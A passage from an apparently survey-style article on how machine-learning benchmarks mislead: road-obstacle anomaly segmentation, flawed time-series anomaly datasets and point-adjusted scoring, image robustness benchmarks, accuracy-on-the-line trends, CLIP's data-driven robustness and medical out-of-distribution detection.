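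*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) has two tasks. In the anomaly track, which has 100 images, an anomaly is any kind of object the network has not seen before. The obstacle track covers only objects on the road. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) counts 388 obstacles in the obstacle track's 327 test images, some of which were taken at night or in snow. It compares this track with LostAndFound-NoKnown, which has 1,709 obstacles and looks much more like Cityscapes.

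The label rule has also caused problems in road benchmarks. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticizes an earlier benchmark for counting children and bicycles as anomalies although Cityscapes contains both, the same fault as including ImageNet objects in an OOD test set. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) also treats objects outside the Cityscapes classes as anomalies and scores detectors pixel by pixel. Its Static part uses objects taken from unrelated datasets and pasted into street scenes. Shoeb and colleagues left it out of their review because many detectors train on pasted objects, so a good score may only mean that the detector detects the pasting.

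*SegmentMeIfYouCan* scores both pixels and whole objects. The pixel metrics are AUPRC (another name for AUPR) and FPR@95, both with anomalous pixels as positives. For the object score, an obstacle counts as found if the flagged area overlaps it well enough. A flagged region counts as a false alarm if too little of it lies on an obstacle. With TP obstacles found, FN missed and FP false alarms,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

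The benchmark averages this over several requirements for the overlap.

Suppose a test contains a crate covering 20,000 pixels and a brick covering 200. A detector that flags the whole crate and nothing else has found 99% of the anomalous pixels. Its AUPRC is at least 99%, and its FPR@95 is 0% because the crate makes up more than 95% of the anomalous pixels. But it has missed one of the two obstacles, so its object F1 is 67%.

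Real detectors also rank differently under the two kinds of score. The table shows results, in percent, that Shoeb and colleagues collected. RbA looks for pixels that don't fit any known class. UEM and LR compare how well a pixel fits a model of outliers with how well it fits a model of known classes. PixOOD uses no outliers in training.

| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles: AUPRC | Object F1 | LostAndFound-NoKnown: AUPRC | Object F1 |
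|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.12 | 57.44 | 79.25 | 59.31 |
| UEM | 94.38 | 43.30 | 81.04 | 46.54 |
| LR | 92.00 | 78.40 | 83.70 | 72.60 |
| PixOOD | 88.90 | 50.82 | 85.07 | 44.41 |
| MSP | 15.72 | 6.25 | 30.14 | 10.32 |

On the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* obstacles, UEM ranks second of 25 entries by AUPRC but 13th by object F1. LR has the best object F1 on both datasets, but its FPR@95 on LostAndFound-NoKnown is 100%, so it would have to flag the entire road to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. This is probably because LR uses a general segmentation model to outline objects, and an object that the model fails to outline gets no score of its own.

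Shoeb and colleagues conclude that the existing datasets are saturated and that new ones should include moving and partly hidden objects. This fits the best pixel scores, but an object F1 of 78% leaves plenty of room for improvement. They also criticize three design choices:

- The benchmarks score only the road area. In a car, another network would have to find that area first, and its mistakes would add to the detector's.
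- The object score ignores predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels. A detector that correctly flags a distant brick of 40 pixels gets no credit for it, and one that scatters tiny false alarms isn't penalised.
- *SegmentMeIfYouCan* sets the threshold for the object score at the value with the best pixel F1 on the test images, which requires labels that an engineer would not have.

Training on outliers greatly improves anomaly detection but harms segmentation of the known classes. In one experiment, AUPRC on the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* obstacles rose from 43% to 82%, while segmentation got about two points worse. The researchers regard such a loss as highly undesirable in practice because ordinary objects are far more common than lost cargo.

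### Four flaws in time-series data

A time-series anomaly detector looks for unusual stretches in a sequence of measurements, such as a server's load or a spacecraft's temperature. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the most popular datasets, which came from Yahoo, Numenta (a software company), NASA and a research group whose collection they call OMNI. They found that most of the individual series had at least one of four flaws.

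**Triviality.** Many anomalies are so obvious that one line of standard code finds them. In some NASA series, a changing signal suddenly freezes, and this line is enough:

`diff(diff(TS)) == 0`

The function `diff` subtracts each value from the next. For the values 4.1, 4.7, 5.2, 5.2, 5.2, the differences are 0.6, 0.5, 0, 0. Taking differences again gives −0.1, −0.5, 0, and the zero marks the part where the value stays constant. Wu and Keogh solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series with similar lines of code. A fixed limit on the change between neighbouring values was enough for more than half of the 367.

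In three of the NASA series, one continuous anomaly makes up more than half of the test data, which is unrealistic because anomalies are supposed to be rare.

Benchmark labels can be wrong. Numenta's record of taxi demand in New York has five labelled events, including Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more that deserved a label just as much, such as Independence Day and a large protest. If a detector found those seven, the benchmark would count them as false alarms.

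Many time series recordings stop when the machine breaks, so the anomaly comes near the end. Because of this **run-to-failure bias**, a rule that always flags the last point would often be right.

Wu and Keogh searched for the best settings separately for each Yahoo series, so their evidence of triviality shows that a simple rule exists for each one, not that an engineer could choose it in advance. Liu and Paparrizos add in *The Elephant in the Room* that easy series can still be useful, because sophisticated methods sometimes fail on them.

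Wu and Keogh wanted researchers to abandon the four collections and offered the UCR Anomaly Archive as a replacement. Each of its 250 series contains exactly one anomaly, so a detector only outputs the most likely location, which is scored as right or wrong. Liu and Paparrizos object that most of these anomalies are artificial, that real series usually contain several, and that some suspicious stretches in the archive are unlabeled.

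### How random flags can win

Scoring can also mislead, even when the labels are perfect. An operator may need only one alert, at any point during a fault, to react in time. Xu and colleagues therefore introduced point adjustment in 2018. If a detector flags any point of an event, the benchmark counts every point of that event as flagged before calculating precision and recall.

Suppose a detector flags 5% of all points at random. The probability that it hits a 100-point event at least once is

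$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

In a series of 10,000 points with five such events, the random detector flags on average 25 of the 500 anomalous points and 475 of the 9,500 normal ones, so precision, recall and F1 are all 5%. After adjustment, about 497 anomalous points count as detected, which raises recall to 99.4%, precision to 51% and F1 to 68%. A detector that flags only 2% of points at random reaches an adjusted F1 of about 77%, because it raises fewer false alarms and still hits 87% of the events. Longer events raise the score further. If the 500 anomalous points form a single event, flagging 1% of points at random gives an adjusted F1 of about 91%.

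Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, credits Kim and colleagues (2022) with showing that random scores could match the best published detectors under this rule. Lyu obtained an adjusted F1 of 0.891 from random scores on artificial data. Liu and Paparrizos found a milder effect on their own benchmark, where a random score ranked 26th against 32 detectors, still ahead of several of them.

Several modified scoring rules still count each event as one success but make it harder to earn credit by luck. Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, which credits a detector with the whole event only if it flags at least K% of the event's points. With K = 20, a detector that flags 5% of points at random would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of earning that credit for a 100-point event. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a variant that requires a flag within the first k points of the event.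 With k = 10, the same random detector would succeed 40% of the time. This variant also stops rewarding alerts that come when the fault is nearly over.

Other replacement metrics don't use point adjustment. Affiliation F1 gives flags more credit the closer they are in time to an event. VUS-ROC and VUS-PR extend the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves. They add a buffer around each event, give partial credit for high scores inside it, and average over different buffer widths, so a detector that reacts slightly late loses little.

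Lyu tested whether random scores could do well on the UCR archive. For each series, he took the best result from six real detectors and checked whether random attempts reached 90% of it. The table shows the share of series on which they did.

| Metric | One random attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, with K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
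| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

All the replacement metrics work reasonably well when a researcher makes only one attempt. They differ when a researcher tries many random seeds and reports the best result. If a series has one short event, random scores can rank it high or low by luck, so the area under the ROC curve varies widely around 50%. Precision stays near the share of anomalous points, a median of 0.34% in this archive, so luck can raise the area under the precision-recall curve only slightly. The six reference detectors were all fairly simple, and a stronger one would have been harder to match. VUS-PR also did well on most of the other five datasets Lyu tried.

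A wide buffer creates a further problem, because it enlarges the area in which a random flag earns credit. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies a correction long used in clustering:

$$\text{Adj}(V) = \frac{V - \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{rand}}]}{V_{\max} - \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{rand}}]}$$

If random scores average 0.60 and a detector gets 0.80 out of a possible 1, its adjusted score is 0.50. The raw 0.80 looks much better, but random scores would reach three quarters of it on average.

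### TSB-AD, a repair of data and metric together

In 2024, Liu and Paparrizos released TSB-AD, which has 1,070 series from 40 datasets. Four annotators removed series with the known flaws but kept 259 of the 367 Yahoo series that Wu and Keogh had wanted to discard. Each detector's settings come from a separate tuning set, and the main metric is VUS-PR.

Their cleaning process could favour the kinds of anomaly that current detectors already find, because they judged a label good if at least one existing detector could find the anomaly. They inspected the other labels further and kept anomalies that seemed truly hard to detect.

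On series with one measurement at each time step, the best of 40 methods was Sub-PCA. It cuts the series into short windows, finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation between them, and flags windows that don't fit those patterns. More than half of the top 12 methods were statistical, and only two were neural networks trained for the task. Neural networks did better on series with many measurements at each step, where a plain convolutional network and a recurrent one called OmniAnomaly were both in the top three. Simple networks generally did better than elaborate transformers.

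Large pretrained models did well on single-point anomalies but worse on long ones. The pretraining data for one of them, MOMENT, included anomaly detection datasets, so its results may be inflated. Some later work has adopted the corrected evaluation. *PaAno* (2026), which proposes a new detector, tests it on TSB-AD without point adjustment.

### Did the rankings survive?

| Field | Faults mended | Faults that remain | Order of methods |
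|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Saturated scores, fixed lighting, public test labels | Very uneven results between objects | Too close to call on the old dataset |
| Roads | Known classes among the anomalies, pixel-only scoring | Tiny obstacles ignored, threshold set on test labels | Broadly stable, but not at the top |
| Time series | Many wrong labels, credit for random flags | Labels checked with existing detectors, best-of-many reporting | Changed substantially |

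The rankings on the inspection benchmarks were already weak, because gaps of less than a point on MVTec AD could be due to chance. The larger gaps on MVTec AD 2 are more informative, but the INP-Former results show that the ranking can still depend on the metric.

Shoeb and colleagues compare two road datasets, and 16 methods have results on both. The rank correlation between the methods' areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) on the two datasets is 0.80, so a method that does poorly on one usually does poorly on the other. But RbA falls from first place on the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* obstacles to seventh on LostAndFound-NoKnown. The top-ranked methods also change depending on whether pixels or objects are scored. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) reports that its method ranked first on *SegmentMeIfYouCan* by object F1 but only fourth by AUPRC.

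The time-series ranking changed most. Liu and Paparrizos note that earlier large comparisons overlooked Sub-PCA, and that one of them ranked KMeansAD, a clustering method, best on multivariate series. In TSB-AD, KMeansAD ranks seventh on such series. Because Liu and Paparrizos changed the data, the metric and the tuning at once, it is unclear which change altered the rankings. Scoring the same stored predictions with the old and new metrics would isolate the metric's effect, and running the detectors with fixed settings on the old and cleaned series would isolate the data's effect.

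## Do gains on robustness benchmarks carry over to other shifts?

Detectors flag unusual inputs, but for a familiar object, such as a dog in a blurred photo, a correct answer is often more useful than a warning. Each robustness benchmark covers only a few of the changes a system may encounter in use, so a gain on one is weak evidence of safety unless it carries over to other changes.

### Three ways to build a shift

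Researchers can alter existing test images, collect new images in the same way as the old ones, or use data in which conditions really changed.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images. These include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital faults such as JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The benchmark is intended for testing networks that have not been trained on these corruptions.

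Some corruptions hide objects more than others, so the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early deep network. If E is the error rate of network f on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \text{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}_c^f$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is 100% for AlexNet by definition, and lower is better. A network can lower it just by classifying clean images better, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts the error on clean images:

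$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s} \left(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

Suppose a network misclassifies 24% of clean images and 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of foggy ones as the fog gets thicker, while AlexNet misclassifies 44% of clean images and 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of foggy ones. The network's corruption error is 250/350, or 71%, which looks like progress. Its relative corruption error is 130/130, or 100%, because fog raises both networks' error rates by the same amount.

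From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found a negligible change in relative robustness. Published scores also need checking before comparison, because papers compute them differently. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), for example, reports average accuracy over 19 corruptions without dividing by AlexNet's errors.

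For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images, called ImageNet-V2. They repeated the procedure behind ImageNet's validation set as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and giving crowd workers similar instructions. Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 was still 11 to 14 points lower than on the original set. ResNet-152's accuracy, for instance, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%.

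Each extra point of accuracy on the old validation set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. This is evidence against the suspicion that years of tuning on the same validation images had inflated the original scores, because newer networks should then have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

The size of the drop depended on how the researchers chose among correctly labelled photographs. For each photograph, they recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the intended class. When this share averaged 73%, close to the original set's 71%, accuracy fell by 11.8 points. It fell by 3.2 points when the share averaged 85%, and rose by 2.1 points when it averaged 93%.

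Some of those shares came from as few as ten workers, so they are noisy, and two sets matched on noisy measurements can still differ. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the shares again and corrected for the resulting bias, which left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Much of the apparent fragility therefore came from a somewhat harder selection of images, although people do about equally well on both sets.

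*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) uses shifts that arise in real applications. It has ten datasets, each divided into domains, such as hospitals, cameras or countries. In Camelyon17, a network classifies small patches of lymph-node tissue by whether they contain a tumour. The data come from five hospitals, and the test hospital does not appear in training. Differences in how hospitals stain their slides are probably the main source of the shift.

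In iWildCam, networks identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. The dataset has 203,029 photographs of 182 species from 323 cameras, and the test photographs come from cameras not used in training. Cameras differ in lighting, angle, vegetation and how often each species appears, so this is not a pure covariate shift. The score weights rare and common species equally because ecologists most need accurate counts of endangered animals.

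One network in WILDS was tested on satellite images from later years than its training data. It identified land use correctly for 55.3% of images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa. The benchmark uses the lower figure as the network's score.

Koh and colleagues included in WILDS only datasets where the shift caused a large drop in accuracy. They left out others, including street scenes from different places and reviews by different users, because accuracy hardly fell. WILDS can therefore be used to test whether a remedy works when a shift causes such a drop, but not to estimate how often real shifts do so.

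### Separating robustness from accuracy

On all of these benchmarks, better classifiers tend to score higher even if they have no special resistance to the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measure how far a network exceeds expectations. They plot ordinary accuracy against accuracy under shift for 78 networks with standard training and fit a trend β. The effective robustness of a network f is its distance above that trend:

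$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

If a network with 75% ordinary accuracy scores 66% under shift, and the trend predicts 60%, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points.

A training method can have a positive value and still lower accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images. This would happen here if the same network scored 80% on ordinary images and 67% on shifted ones without the method. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes, which in this example is −1 point.

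One test takes video frames that people see as nearly identical and scores each network on the frame it handles worst. Networks trained to resist adversarial images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test. But for ResNet-50s, adversarial training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points.

### Do synthetic tests predict natural shifts?

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions to see whether resistance to artificial changes carries over to unaltered photographs. Among the networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness on corrupted images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

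No single corruption predicted all the natural shifts either. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur were among the better predictors, but training on images altered in those ways did not give networks substantial effective robustness on newly collected datasets.

The correlations are low partly because effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 varied little among the more accurate networks, where the largest value was about two points. Gains were larger on the renditions in ImageNet-R, and some training on artificially distorted images did help there. A network trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, which distorts images by altering their internal representation, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

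More varied training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, but it helped unevenly. On ImageNet-V2, the accuracy of a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the trend, while that of a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from Google was 0.2 points below it. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on smaller random portions of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness (accuracy relative to the trend) stayed the same, which suggests that the number of images matters less than their variety.

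### Training on lookalikes of the test

Researchers who use ImageNet-C usually remove its corruptions from their training images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, show that this precaution is too weak. In one experiment, they trained networks on images made by overlaying slightly shifted copies of the same picture. No training image had motion blur, but the overlaid copies closely resembled it, and the networks became better at recognising motion-blurred images. Overlaying copies with altered colours did not help.

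They measured this similarity with the features of a trained network. Let f(t) be the average change that a transformation t causes in those features. For a training scheme that produces a set A of transformations, the distance to a corruption c is

$$d(A, c) = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

The minimum matters because a network can learn from a few relevant examples. In a test with impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over the image, error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

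Mintun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, augmenting the data with 512 combinations of nine simple transformations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a combination's distance from the corruption and the network's error on it was above 0.6, so training with combinations closer to a corruption usually led to lower error on it.

They then built ImageNet-C-bar from ten new corruptions that lie far from those in ImageNet-C. They chose the corruptions to match ImageNet-C's difficulty for a ResNet-50 with standard training, and did so before looking at how other training schemes performed. The table gives error rates, with the improvement over standard training in brackets. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, and AutoAugment applies automatically chosen combinations of transformations.

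| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% (3.1) | 55.7% (2.0) |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% (8.8) | 56.6% (1.1) |
| AugMix | 49.2% (8.9) | 52.4% (5.3) |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% (17.1) | 48.3% (9.4) |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its own. The remaining gains depend on two of the ten new corruptions. Without those two, Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would be almost level with standard training, and AugMix would be about three points better.

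Networks whose robustness came from something other than augmentation did not show the same decline, so ImageNet-C-bar is not harder than ImageNet-C in general. A large network pretrained on Instagram photographs had an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar, and a small vision transformer did better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C.

Similarity may also explain why two teams disagreed about real images. Dan Hendrycks and others found that training on artificial blur helped with naturally blurry photographs, while Taori and colleagues saw little transfer from synthetic to natural shifts. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both can be right because the two teams used different corruptions and photographs, but they did not test this on real images.

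They recommend splitting corruptions into training, validation and test groups that look different from one another, just as researchers split images. The advice is still relevant, since *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness.

### Accuracy on the line

Measuring effective robustness requires a clear trend to compare with. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such trends across more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. For many shifts, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on the shifted data almost perfectly. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the trend line but not above it.

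The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for. The line was fitted after both accuracies were rescaled with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Newly collected CIFAR-10 images (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
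| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images in WILDS | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line can arise. Each of two classes is a round Gaussian cloud. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and it also tilts the line between their centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier in many dimensions, this gives approximately

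$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})$$

If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy gets about 82% under shift, and one with 99% gets about 95%. The tilt has little effect on accuracy, because in a high-dimensional space a random direction is almost perpendicular to the directions the classifier has learned to use.

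The model also predicts when the linear trend should fail. Pretraining data may contain information about the direction of the shift, which could raise a network's accuracy above the trend. On iWildCam, pretrained networks did follow a different trend from those trained from scratch, but on CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images both followed the same one. The trend should also fail if the shift changes the shape of the class distributions, as adding equal noise to every pixel does. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

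Camelyon17 is the most worrying exception. Networks with 95% accuracy on the hospitals they were trained on scored between about 50%, which is chance level, and 95% on a new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. A hospital that chose among these networks by ordinary accuracy could pick one that does no better than chance, and it could find this out only by testing the network on labelled slides from the new hospital.

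### Plain training and its rivals

If most changes to training only move a network along the line, methods designed for shifted data should have little advantage over plain training. Research on domain generalisation tests such methods by training a network on several domains, such as paintings, cartoons and photographs, and then having it classify images from another, such as sketches.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, which gives every method the same networks, datasets and tuning effort. They compared eight methods designed for domain generalization with plain training, which minimises average error over all the training images. When carefully implemented, plain training matched or beat the other methods overall. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that earlier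 gains had come largely from inconsistent evaluation.

The result depends partly on how researchers choose a method's settings. They can use held-out images from the training domains, a whole held-out training domain, or images from the test domain itself. When they used images from the test domain, some specialised methods beat plain training. On one collection of photographs from four sources, plain training averaged 77.8% accuracy, while C-DANN, which trains a network to produce features that don't reveal which domain an image came from, averaged 80.2%. A developer who has no labelled images from the new domain could not choose settings this way.

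*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises DomainBed for not dealing explicitly with pretrained weights, which can leak information about the test domain. Networks in this field often start from weights trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs, so photographs are hardly an unseen domain for them. In DomainBed, plain training scored 97.8% when photographs were the held-out domain and 79.1% when sketches were. This gap could come from leakage or from photographs being easier to recognise.

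### When a straight line is a bad sign

Plain training might also do well because the tests lack the shifts that would make it fail. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They focus on spurious correlations, patterns that help on the training distribution but can fail elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a network trained on images of cows on grass and camels on sand, which learns to recognise the ground rather than the animals.

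Suppose the ground matches the animal in 90% of the training photographs. A network that uses only the ground is right 90% of the time, and one that uses the animal is right 85% of the time. In photographs from another country, the ground matches in 88% of cases, so the ground network is still more accurate, at 88% to 85%. If we plot each network's accuracy on these photographs against its accuracy on the training photographs, the two points lie on a rising line. In a third set, the ground matches in only 30% of cases, and the ground network is less accurate, at 30% to 85%.

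Salaudeen and colleagues contend that the shifts in many popular benchmarks leave spurious correlations mostly intact. On such a benchmark, models with higher ordinary accuracy also have higher accuracy under the shift, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Plain training appears best, and a method that stopped a model from relying on spurious correlations would not score higher for doing so. They conclude that benchmarks with this pattern are unfit for testing whether a method resists spurious correlations.

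Those benchmarks are still useful despite this argument. If a system's future inputs will resemble the photographs from the other country, the ground network is the better choice, and the line is a helpful guide. A benchmark built to contain damaging reversals cannot show whether they are common in deployment, but a developer who fears a particular shortcut needs a test in which that shortcut fails.

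Existing benchmarks can also contain reversals that disappear in the average. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 shifted images belong to group A and 400 to group B.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Group A | Group B | All shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older network | 80% | 70% | 50% | 62% |
| Newer network | 90% | 90% | 40% | 70% |

A newer network can do better than an older one on a shifted test set as a whole but worse on a group of images within it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches for such groups. In widely used benchmarks, it found subsets, sometimes more than half of the shifted images, on which networks with higher accuracy on unshifted images did worse. A search through many possible subsets can turn up some by chance, but the images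 in these subsets have recognisable content in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Faulty labels can also reverse the trend. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make ordinary and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. Memorisation is a plausible cause. A network may fit a mislabelled picture by relying on an irrelevant detail, and this does little harm until a shift changes that detail in many other pictures.

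### Did CLIP's gains come from its method or its data?

CLIP seemed to be an exception to this pattern. It did far better on ImageNet's shifted test sets than ImageNet-trained networks with similar accuracy on the standard test set. But it also differed from those networks in several ways at once: it had much more training data, learned from captions instead of class labels, and was trained to match images with text.

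In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Alex Fang and others separated the possible causes of CLIP's large robustness gains. They ruled out training set size, the use of language and the training objective. Robustness did change substantially when they replaced ImageNet pictures and their captions with YFCC, a different collection of captioned photographs. They concluded that the gains come mainly from the choice of training distribution, and that language helps mainly by making large, varied datasets easier to assemble.

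Varied training data could make a network more robust by teaching it features that work on unfamiliar images, or simply by including images similar to the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested the second explanation by removing training images that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's own images do. The retrained models lost little accuracy and were still far more robust than ImageNet-trained networks, so near-copies of the test images could not explain the gains.

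But removing the closest matches to a sketch of a dog leaves many other sketches in the training data. Mayilvahanan and others call this domain contamination in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They trained a classifier to tell natural images from renditions, such as drawings, and used it to extract 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from a large web collection. A CLIP model trained only on the natural images did much worse on renditions. They conclude that the original CLIP did well on renditions because its training data included such images.

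Together, the three studies show that the source of the training data matters more for robustness than the training method, and that robustness to renditions depends mainly on whether the data includes them. This also supports the earlier suspicion that sketches are barely a distribution shift for CLIP.

CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-R is measured against networks that trained on few renditions, if any, so it partly reflects what was in CLIP's training data. The gain is still useful for a system that will receive sketches, because a network that has seen sketches will handle them better. But it does not show that CLIP will do well on kinds of images that are missing from the web.

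A high score on ImageNet-C is weaker evidence of generalisation for a vision model trained on billions of web images than for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, because web photographs are often blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. *LAION-C* (2025) introduces a replacement designed to fall outside even web-scale training data. It also reports laboratory psychophysics tests on people, so a model's errors can be compared with human ones. The benchmark will need updating if similar images become common in training sets.

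### From ImageNet to practical tasks

Developers often retrain an ImageNet network for their own task, so they also need to know whether a network that does better on ImageNet is a better starting point. An earlier study by Simon Kornblith and others found that it usually is, and that accuracy on other image datasets rises roughly linearly with ImageNet accuracy.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected to solve practical problems, such as classifying images from wildlife cameras and satellites. On several of the datasets, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently perform better.

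Gains in robustness can also fail to transfer. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on real satellite images. On some of the practical tasks Fang and colleagues studied, data augmentation helped even though a better network design did not. A developer who chose the network with the best ImageNet score and left its training unchanged would have missed that improvement.

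## What happens when detectors meet real shift in medicine and ecology?

A network that does better on ImageNet is not always a better starting point for wildlife or satellite images. Detection scores may not transfer any more reliably, though researchers sometimes assume that they transfer. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained generative networks to make covariate-shifted and near-OOD test images. Classifiers that did better on these images also did better on the usual test sets. Mukhoti and colleagues infer that researchers may not need a separate OOD dataset. This inference assumes that the usual benchmarks reflect real-world performance, but they write in their introduction that nothing guarantees this.

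Agreement between two benchmarks cannot test that assumption, because both could measure an ability that matters little in practice. Testing it requires data from the fields where people want to use detectors, and some is now available from medicine and marine biology.

### Medical images overturn the ranking

*OpenMIBOOD* tests 24 post-hoc detectors on three medical tasks, using 14 datasets.

| The network learns to recognise | Covariate shift | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
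|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing cells and their lookalikes on tissue slides | Other scanners | Other cancers, from people and dogs | Cervical and breast cells with other stains |
| Instruments in smoke-free frames of gallbladder surgery | Medium or heavy smoke | Instruments from other operations | Bowel polyps and eye surgery |
| Alzheimer's disease or normal cognition in one type of brain MRI | Another scanner or another type of MRI | Strokes, brain tumours and CT scans | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

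The CT scans show why the label rule is awkward in medicine. They come from the same group of people as the MRI scans, so the labels still apply and the change is technically a covariate shift. The benchmark's designers count them as near-OOD because brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT, which makes the network's answers unreliable. In contrast to full-spectrum detection, they also want detectors to flag the milder covariate shifts, because medical training data is often too scarce for a network to generalise well.

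The next table compares near-OOD AUROC, in percent, on ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5 with the average over the three medical tasks.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K | Medical images |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.17 | 57.57 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 58.67 |
| MSP | 76.02 | 53.19 |
| Energy | 75.89 | 48.81 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 80.74 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 71.10 | 71.58 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 55.44 | 78.61 |

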